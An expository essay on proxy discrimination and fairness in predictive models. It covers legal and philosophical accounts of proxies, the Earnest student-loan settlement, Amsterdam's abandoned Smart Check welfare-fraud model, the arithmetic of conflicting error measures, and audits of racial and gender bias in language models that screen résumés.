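If a disease model relies on a texture that differs by race, or a bank's model relies on a postcode, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether the model is using race. *Why the Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) sorts their answers by whether statistics, history or somebody's intentions connect the neutral input to the protected attribute.

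She tests them on two invented cases. In the first, the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, but the insurer's algorithm charges more to members of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In the second, a bank's algorithm has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict repayment, which disadvantages Black and Latino borrowers. Hellman calls this "unintentional redlining", after banks' old practice of refusing to lend in Black neighbourhoods.

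The statistical account comes from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. For them, a neutral practice becomes proxy discrimination when it is useful to the decision-maker because of its link to the protected attribute. For a linear regression, this has an exact form. Let $b$ be the weight that a model gives to the neutral input when the protected attribute is hidden. Then

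$$b = \beta + \gamma\,\delta,$$

where $\beta$ is the weight the input would get if the model could see the attribute, $\gamma$ is the weight the attribute itself would get, and $\delta$ measures how much the attribute rises with the input. The product $\gamma\delta$ is the part of the weight that the input has borrowed from the attribute.

In the Facebook case, membership doesn't help predict anyone's health once their genes are known, so $\beta$ is roughly zero and the model gives membership weight only because it correlates with genetic risk. In Prince and Schwarcz's version of the case, the group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Higher prices for members would fall mainly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz argue that membership would be a proxy for genetic risk and probably not for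 race. Membership would predict claims just as well if race were added to the model.

In the redlining case, Hellman thinks the statistical account gives the wrong answer. Postcodes also track income and wealth, so they would still predict repayment if the model knew everyone's race, and $\beta$ is well above zero. She takes Prince and Schwarcz to require that *all* of an input's usefulness come from the protected attribute. Their article requires this only "at least in part", a much weaker condition. On that wording, a postcode is a proxy for race if any of its weight comes from its correlation with race, provided that the bank has no unprotected data that would capture the same information more directly. A bank that knows its customers' incomes and savings might then not be discriminating, while a bank with the same customers but less data about them would be. This result is odd, but it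 gives the bank a reason to collect better data.

Prince and Schwarcz argue that a learning system will almost inevitably find proxies when it loses access to an attribute with predictive power that nothing else captures directly. They add that if it can't use the obvious proxies, it will find less obvious ones. The mortgage study shows how much this prediction depends on the attribute's predictive power. Other inputs carried some information about race, so $\delta$ was not zero, but race added little to a forecast of default. Because $\gamma$ was small, the other inputs could pick up little predictive power from race. In X-rays, $\delta$ can be enormous, and $\gamma$ depends on who happened to be ill in the training data.

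One remedy they propose is to make firms use statistical models that isolate the predictive power of the unprotected inputs. A firm could fit its model with race included, which brings each input's weight down from $b$ to $\beta$, and then score every applicant as if they were of the same race. But the firm has to know people's race to train the model, and most lenders outside the mortgage market do not know it.

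As Hellman presents it, the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's account defines a proxy by its causal history rather than by statistics. An input is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against their group, whether or not it correlates with group membership today. American postcodes easily meet this definition because of the history of housing discrimination. The Facebook group probably doesn't, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

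The test in American constitutional law is intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifelong preference for civil service jobs, at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. By this standard, neither of Hellman's cases involves a proxy, and machine learning will hardly ever involve one unless someone intends to use it for that purpose.

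| Account | Facebook group | Unintentional redlining |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, as Hellman reads it: all the usefulness is borrowed | Proxy | Not a proxy |
| Statistical, as Prince and Schwarcz word it: some of it is | Proxy | Depends on the bank's other data |
| Historical: past discrimination explains the link | Probably not a proxy | Proxy |
| Intentional: someone chose the input for its link | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

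Hellman does not think more examples would settle the matter, because people do use the word in all these ways. She argues that they really want to know when to treat the use of a neutral trait as if it were use of the protected one. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some traits at all, and people disagree about both. An algorithm has no reasons, so it can't discriminate if discrimination means acting for a reason, but it can if it is enough that a person's race causes worse treatment.

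She thinks that causes are enough, and that the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on these grounds tends to demean them. A neutral trait should therefore count as a proxy when using it sends a similar message. In her view, marking down job applicants from Wellesley, a women's college, clearly meets this test, and using postcodes plausibly does too, because people remember redlining. She thinks a preference for students whose parents did not go to college does not meet it, even if a university adopts the preference to admit more Black and Latino students.

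This works fairly well for traits that people recognise, but much less well for X-rays. A texture that no radiologist can see has no public meaning and can't demean anyone, so on Hellman's view it could hardly be a proxy for race, even if a model used it to send sick Black patients home. It is more useful for a hospital to ask, as Yang and colleagues did, whether the model makes more mistakes about one group and whether a shortcut is the reason.

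### A college's default rate

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle several complaints, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). One complaint concerned a proxy, the Cohort Default Rate, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college to show how often its former students default on their loans.

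Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used this rate to calculate a subscore that counted toward the applicant's total score. Applicants with higher totals got better interest rates. In the settlement, titled *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose points. Earnest denies the allegations and settled without admitting anything.

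A college's default rate describes an applicant's classmates. A nurse who has never missed a payment loses points because other people from her college defaulted. This can still be rational for a lender, for the same reason that pulling a noisy test score towards the group's average was rational in Khani and Liang's analysis. Nobody has published figures showing how well the rate predicted default among Earnest's applicants, or how much of that predictive power would remain in a model that included race, so we cannot judge the rate by the statistical account. The rate is probably objectionable on Johnson's account, given how long American colleges were segregated and how unequally states funded them. It is probably not objectionable on the intentional account, since the attorney general alleged that Earnest knew or should have known that the practice was unfair, but not that Earnest chose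 the rate in order to exclude anyone.

Earnest's refinancing model began as what the settlement calls a scorecard, with variables and weights that people picked because they expected them to predict default. The default rate got its weight this way rather than through training. The case is therefore little evidence of what a learning algorithm would have done, although the state's press release presents it as a case about artificial intelligence. Earnest's later model for new student loans is more relevant. The attorney general alleged that Earnest designed it at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained to predict past decisions will copy whatever was wrong with them, as the model that predicted police searches did.

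Underwriters at Earnest also had a good deal of freedom to override the scores. Until 2018, they could give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, for example, whatever the model recommended. The settlement describes colleagues discussing one another's biases in internal messages, and says that applicants with similar finances got different decisions. This suggests that having people rather than algorithms decide on loans would not by itself prevent unequal treatment.

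Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the default rate or a college's ranking in any model. If Prince and Schwarcz are right, that ban will achieve little by itself, because a learning algorithm could infer much of the same information from other details of an applicant's education and career. The terms about results are more promising. Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and keep a record of each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, for loans it makes, whether the borrower repaid. Someone could use these records to check whether the model overestimates the risk of one group, but they would also need to know the applicants' race. Lenders outside the mortgage market commonly estimate it, using surnames and addresses as proxies.

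### US credit law in late 2026

The attorney general argued that Earnest broke ECOA each time it used the default rate, and so also broke the state's consumer protection law. The federal part of this argument is now in doubt. ECOA does not mention disparate impact, but for decades Regulation B, which implements the act, referred to an "effects test", another name for the same doctrine.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, issued a rule on April 22, 2026 that removed this test. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The CFPB (2026) used its rule-making powers under ECOA and the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the agency. It argued that the wording of ECOA, unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, does not provide for such claims (WBK, *CFPB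 Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*). The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 21 (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

The same rule makes it harder for lenders to use race to a group's benefit. ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes for people poorly served by ordinary lending, but lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. A lender whose model underestimates Black borrowers' creditworthiness therefore has fewer ways to correct for it openly, and the CFPB will not hold the lender liable under ECOA for the unequal results.

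According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued over the CFPB's rule in federal court in Washington on May 27, 2026, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority. "The statute did not change," said Lisa Rice, the alliance's head. The alliance warns that the rule makes lenders more likely to use harmful algorithms. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether judges will accept the agency's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

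The rule changes only the regulation under ECOA. Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015. States have their own statutes. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the default rate was an unfair and deceptive practice under state law, and a future case could try to rest on that claim alone.

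## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam checked its welfare-fraud model for unequal errors before putting it into use. The city built software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications to investigate, and found that it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. The city corrected the software and tested it on real applicants in 2023. In that test, it wrongly flagged different groups more often, and the city abandoned the project.

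Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national tax authorities had used an algorithm to profile parents who claimed childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, mostly migrants and the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, another algorithm ranked welfare recipients by factors such as their clothing and fluency in Dutch.

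Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and to find real problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay the excess. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to spare up to 125 people from debt collectors.

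Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters the model and its documentation, but European privacy law stopped it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce a few of its own earlier results.

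### What Smart Check learned from

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations of welfare recipients, each labelled as "investigation worthy" or not. The city conceded that this label was open to interpretation. Unlike the existence of an undeclared bank account, whether an untidy application deserved an investigator's time is a matter of opinion. The model would learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' opinions, as happened with the police searches.

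Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, income, housing situation, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes, because they might act as proxies for ethnicity. An early version used the applicant's year of birth. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the city dropped that input after objections from the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their representatives. The model was therefore group-blind, and its designers took more care to avoid proxies than most.

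They also chose a type of model that people can inspect, an explainable boosting machine. In its basic form it learns one curve for each input and adds up the results:

$$\text{score before conversion to a probability} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})$$

Anyone can plot $f_1$ and see how much a given amount of savings adds to the score. But the curve for "number of addresses" doesn't show whether migrants move more often, so the city still had to test the results for each group.

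Applications that scored above 0.56 went to a member of staff, who worked through a checklist and decided whether to pass them to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt (2025), a legal scholar at Leiden, reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that applicants could refuse to have Smart Check process their data, though none did. Çapkurt thinks the staff had enough discretion that the EU's ban on decisions based solely on profiling probably did not apply. A flag could still have serious consequences, because investigators may demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate.

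### Four ways to count a wrong flag

Lighthouse Reports published figures on how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality. "Wrongly flagged" here means the model flagged someone whose application did not warrant investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
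| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The size and direction of the model's bias depended on the measure used. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants by the false positive share and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. By the false discovery rate, Dutch applicants were worse off, because flags against them were more often mistaken.

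The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of pointless investigations. It thought the false discovery rate put too much weight on the model's efficiency and too little on the harm done to vulnerable people. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because staff need to check only the people the model flagged. Calculating the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order, and nobody normally investigates those.

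The choice meant that even complete success would leave innocent non-Dutch applicants more likely to be flagged than innocent Dutch applicants. The published figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as investigation-worthy. Suppose the city had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group. Those flags would fall on the 53% of Dutch applicants and the 40% of non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate, so an innocent Dutch applicant would have a 28% chance of being flagged and an innocent non-Dutch applicant a 37% chance.

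### Why the measures conflict

This conflict follows from the arithmetic of counting errors. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set it out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) with an identity that holds for any model and any group:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

FPR is the false positive rate, and $p$ is the base rate, the share of the group's members who are real cases. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the model misses.

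The identity follows from counting the people in a group of $N$. The group contains $pN$ real cases, of which the model catches $pN(1-\text{FNR})$. For every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, so the model wrongly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ people. Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who have done nothing wrong gives the false positive rate.

Now suppose a model works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates. In each group, 60% of its flags are correct and it misses 40% of the real cases.

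| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Real cases caught | 300 of 500 | 180 of 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People with nothing to investigate | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. To bring that risk down to 17% while keeping 60% of flags correct, the model would have to miss 74% of the real cases in group A. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise all three measures, however much data it has.

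The identity splits the gap in false positive rates for Amsterdam's first model into three factors. Non-Dutch applicants' higher base rate multiplied their false positive rate by 1.67 relative to Dutch applicants. The model also caught a larger share of the real cases among them, which multiplied it by another 1.33. Its flags against them were more often correct, which multiplied it by 0.76. Multiplied together, the three factors give the 1.70 gap in the table. But the base rates come from caseworkers' judgements about people someone had already decided to investigate. If those decisions were prejudiced, part of the 1.67 reflects that prejudice, and the identity can't be used to work out how much.

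The argument over these measures began with COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of White defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant nearly the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with such a rating did reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. When base rates differ that much, a model with similar predictive values for both groups will have very different false positive rates, unless it misses far more of the reoffenders in one group.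 ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended, while Northpointe's matters to a judge, who would otherwise have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. Neither side could establish how much the base rates reflected crime and how much they reflected policing.

The identity rules out equality on every measure at once, but a badly made model can still improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes a little too far in calling it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one disparity will increase another. In Amsterdam, though, the gap in the false discovery rate did grow substantially when the city narrowed the gap in false positives.

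### What a threshold decides

A model like Smart Check produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to set the threshold at which an investigator gets involved. A lower threshold catches more improper applications but leads to investigations of more people who have done nothing wrong. A higher one lets through more mistaken payments, including some that recipients will later have to return.

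Write $s$ for the probability that an application has a real problem, $C_w$ for the harm of wrongly investigating someone and $C_m$ for the harm of missing a real case. Investigating has an expected harm of $(1-s)\,C_w$, and letting the application through has an expected harm of $s\,C_m$. Investigating is the better choice when

$$s > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_m}$$

Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 implies that a wrongful investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case (0.56 divided by 0.44), even if nobody ever discussed that ratio. A threshold of 0.9 would imply that it is nine times as bad.

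This reasoning holds only if the scores are true probabilities, and for new applicants they almost certainly were not. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, because they came from people whom the city had already found suspicious. Caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the beneficiary population. Suppose that 7% of new applicants really deserved an investigation and that they otherwise resembled the cases in the records. A score of 0.56, which means odds of 1.27 to 1 in a population where half are real cases, would then correspond to odds of

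$$1.27 \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

or a probability of about 9%. At that level the city would be treating a missed case as ten times as bad as a wrongful investigation, the reverse of what the 0.56 seems to say, without anyone having changed a line of code.

### Reweighting the records

The city ran its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the test showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article republished by the Pulitzer Center.

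The designers could not delete nationality, since it was never an input. They changed how much each training record counted instead. Suppose the records contain 100 non-Western people, 60 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 Western people, 40 of them investigation-worthy. Counting each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the other 40 non-Western people as 1.25 gives 50 of each. The opposite weights do the same for the Western group. The trainer then minimises the weighted error

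$$\sum_i w_i \times \text{error}_i,$$

in a version of the records where nationality and the label have nothing to do with each other. An input that was useful only because it hinted at nationality is no longer useful, and the model stops relying on it. Like the remedy that Prince and Schwarcz suggest for proxies, the method requires the designers to know people's group during training but not when the model scores a new application.

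Training still only optimizes the objective it is given, but the city has now added a preference for equal treatment to that objective. Whether the edited records are closer to the truth than the originals depends on where the original difference came from. If caseworkers had been harder on non-Western applicants, the weights undo some of the damage. If the groups really differed, the weights make the model less accurate to spread its mistakes more evenly. The data cannot show which case applies, just as they could not distinguish the unfair tests from the underestimated students in the simulation.

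On the test data, the method made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured, got wider.

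### The pilot

Smart Check scored 1,582 new applications during the pilot, which the city dates from April to August 2023, and flagged 408 of them, about a quarter. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and applicants with Dutch nationality more likely than those without it. In the first model, both gaps had been the other way round. Lighthouse Reports also found that applicants with children were wrongly flagged more often.

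Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports concluded that it led mostly to more investigations and was barely more likely than the old process to find applications that deserved one. The city says on its project page that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Çapkurt, citing the city's evaluation, also reports that it selected cases more effectively. Lighthouse Reports published the totals and code behind its analysis, while the city gives no figures on its project page. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel, which a fair comparison would require.

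Part of the failure comes from training the model on suspicious cases and then using it on ordinary ones, which makes it flag too many people and makes its flags less reliable. For example, if a model flags 60% of real cases and 40% of everyone else, six in ten flags are correct when half the applicants are real cases, but only one in ten when 7% are. Lighthouse Reports points out that a higher threshold would have dealt with the excess flags, but it may not have corrected the reversal between groups, for which Lighthouse offers no firm explanation.

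Smart Check's weights may have overcorrected. They cancelled a difference between nationalities among people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate in earlier years. If that difference was smaller among everyone who applied in 2023, Dutch applicants would get more of the wrongful flags. In the same way, the bonus that made up for the imaginary college's unfair tests would favour the minority if the college switched to fair tests and kept the formula.

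Chance may also have played a part. Suppose that half of the 408 flags were wrong and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in eight. Estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model that looked fair to migrants overall might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Splitting the pilot's applicants by sex, four age bands, three kinds of nationality and three kinds of parenthood makes 72 groups, with an average of 22 applications and fewer than six flags in each, too few for any statistical test to find a moderate bias.

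The verdicts on the flagged applications may also be biased, because people made them. In the city's test of its old process, caseworkers had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same two groups that did badly in the pilot. If the staff who checked the flags readily agreed that a foreigner's application looked suspicious but gave Dutch applicants the benefit of the doubt, more of the flags against Dutch applicants would count as mistakes. The totals can't show whether this happened.

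An applicant's income, housing and past benefits are related both to nationality and to whether they have children. When the reweighting changed how the model used those inputs to help one group, it also changed the scores of other applicants, including parents. A city spokesperson said after publication that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

### The decision to stop

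In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project, as De Zwart had recommended earlier that month. The city council agreed in April 2024. De Koning, the pilot's manager, had wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The work had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

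Some critics thought the city should never have started. In March 2022, the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing everyone's data to find them was disproportionate. This is a strong argument against screening for fraud alone, since almost any method will produce mostly false alarms when real cases are that rare. It is weaker against Smart Check, which also looked for honest mistakes, because these are more common. De Zwart doubted that it was legitimate to judge people by the past behaviour of others, an objection that no choice of fairness measure can resolve. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied for them. Such a model would also have unequal errors, but the people it wrongly flagged would get a letter about benefits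 instead of a visit from an investigator.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, had the opposite complaint. Stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found them biased, and nobody had systematically tried to correct their bias. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold algorithms to a higher standard. When reporters asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, about the caseworkers' bias, she said the council had always known about it.

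Çapkurt reports that the city stopped because it could not rule out bias "with certainty", and replies that nobody ever can, so the question is how much bias is acceptable. Berkers and Chen are right that the city's standard rules out too much, since the caseworkers would have to stop too. A better reason for stopping is that a new system that exposes every applicant to automated suspicion should bring some clear benefit, and after four years of work the city had not convincingly shown one.

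Groot Wassink later told the council, in the city's 2024 letter *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, that the city could not prevent bias in its staff because everyone has some. He announced a pilot in which investigators would check randomly chosen cases as well as suspicious ones. Random checks show how often people whom nobody suspected have a problem, which neither the caseworkers' files nor Smart Check's flags could show. They would also have made far better training data than 3,400 investigations of people already under suspicion.

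## Language models that screen job applicants

Smart Check learned from records of the kind of decision it was built to make. When an employer asks a chatbot to judge a résumé, the chatbot may have no such records, so its answer can depend on what it learned in pre-training about names like the applicant's.

For a passage with the words $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the error that pre-training reduces is

$$-\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

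which is small if the model gave a high probability to each word that actually followed. If people write about nurses named Emily more often than nurses named Gerald, a model that expects this will predict their writing better. The indifference claim holds for this task, since the model uses the name only because doing so reduces its error. But the error is about what people write, and the employer wants to know who would do the job well.

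### How early the associations appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training. They gave each one pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. In a one-billion-weight version of the open model OLMo 2, this score rose fastest during the first 130,000 training steps, about 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills.

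To find out whether the stereotypes came from the training text, the researchers counted how often the words occurred near each other. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u, v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u, v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $u$ is the word for the group, $v$ is the description, and $P(u,v)$ reflects how often $u$ appears within 40 words of $v$. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the flattering description from that of the stereotype. Suppose "lazy" occurs 10,000 times in the text and "Italy" appears near it 30 times, while "diligent" occurs 4,000 times and "Italy" appears near it 6 times. The rates are 0.3% and 0.15%, so the difference in PMI is $\log_2 2 = 1$ in favour of the stereotype.

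Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the pairs with larger differences were also the ones where the model preferred the stereotype, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such correlation in untrained models, but it was consistently positive from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, an older open model. Step 2,000 is about a thousandth of the way through OLMo 2's pre-training.

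This is good evidence that the models absorb stereotypes along with the rest of the language, though a correlation can't prove it. Changing the training text had less consistent effects. The team compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of text and found that leaving out Reddit brought the gender score closer to 50%, but moved the race score up on one set of sentence pairs and down on another. A developer trying to remove a stereotype would not know in advance which source of text to leave out.

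### What post-training changes

Developers use post-training partly to stop models from saying offensive things, but it changed these associations little in the three small model families that Yahia and colleagues compared before and after post-training. The preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three.

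The researchers also looked inside the models. They added noise to the word for the group, which disrupted the model's usual preference, and then restored the original internal values at one place in the network to see how much of the preference came back. They repeated the test using values from the model's other version, either pre-trained values in the post-trained model or the reverse. These values restored the preference about as well as the model's own, so post-training had apparently left the internal representation of the stereotype intact.

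These scores can be misleading. One model scored 57% on gender and 21% on religion before training. An untrained model has no stereotypes, so those numbers must come from the wording of the sentences and the way software splits them into pieces. After 20,000 steps the religion score had risen to 41%, which still looks "anti-stereotyped" if 50% is taken as neutral, so the change during training is more informative than the score itself. Some categories are also very small. The score for physical appearance is based on 72 pairs, and it varied by 19 points between models that differed only in their random starting conditions.

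The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and the comparisons of internal values used models with about one billion. Commercial chatbots are much larger, and their post-training may well have a larger effect. Preferring one sentence to another is also different from rejecting an applicant, so researchers run résumé audits as well.

### Text matching that favoured White names

In a résumé audit, researchers give a decision-maker identical résumés under different names. Economists developed the method by sending fictitious applications to real employers, and it is easy to apply to software.

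Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three *embedding models*, which turn a document into a long list of numbers instead of writing an answer. If $a$ is the list for a job description and $b$ the list for a résumé, their similarity is

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

and the software picks the résumés with the highest values. The researchers put 120 first names, all followed by the surname Williams, at the top of 554 real résumés and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.

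The models significantly favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the tests and female-associated names in 11.1%. They favoured male names over female names more often than the reverse, but names associated with Black men did worst. In some comparisons, the models preferred the other group's names in every test.

The 85.1% figure is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the preference was in each. In the smallest tests, which involved 160 résumés, a split of 93 to 67 would be statistically significant. In a larger test, a more even split could also be significant.

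Wilson and Caliskan also found that the results depended on how common the names were. In one set, they chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black men's names, roughly in line with the US population. Matching the names by frequency in a different way could change which race did better in most tests. Some of the apparent effect of race may therefore be an effect of rare names. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, could raise the number of biased results by 22.2%.

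### Chat models that favoured Black and female candidates

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked chat models whether to interview each job candidate. They used real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. Each prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

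The instructions kept the gaps close to zero when the prompt was simple. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews more often than White candidates with the same résumés, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in the open model Mistral Small grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the models to select only the top 10% of candidates could also produce a gap. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

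Deleting the name would not have solved this. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymous résumés and added one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which have mostly White students. The models favoured the graduates of the Black colleges. A college also indicates prestige and location, but suppressing the models' internal representation of race greatly reduced the gap. This is the redundant encoding that the mortgage study looked for, and in this test it changed decisions.

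The models' preference for Black applicants is unlikely to be a correction for résumés that understate what those applicants can do. The bonus for minority students in the simulation with unfair tests was such a correction, but it was based on records of the students' actual grades. These models had no record of anyone's work, and the gap jumped from 2 points to 11 when someone pasted in a careers page.

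### Audits of newer models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 chat models released between May 2023 and April 2026. It gave each model 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. The model answered yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview.

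The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. In every thousand pairs, it accepted only the White candidate about 40 times and only the Black candidate about 18 times, and made the same decision for both in the rest. For comparison, the researchers cite a gap of 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies.

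None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women, with Claude 3 Haiku favouring them by as much as 5.80 points.

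Tests that only compare résumés with different names can miss the effect of having a name at all. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit, avoids this by including résumés without names. It found that one Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name, while a Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with none.

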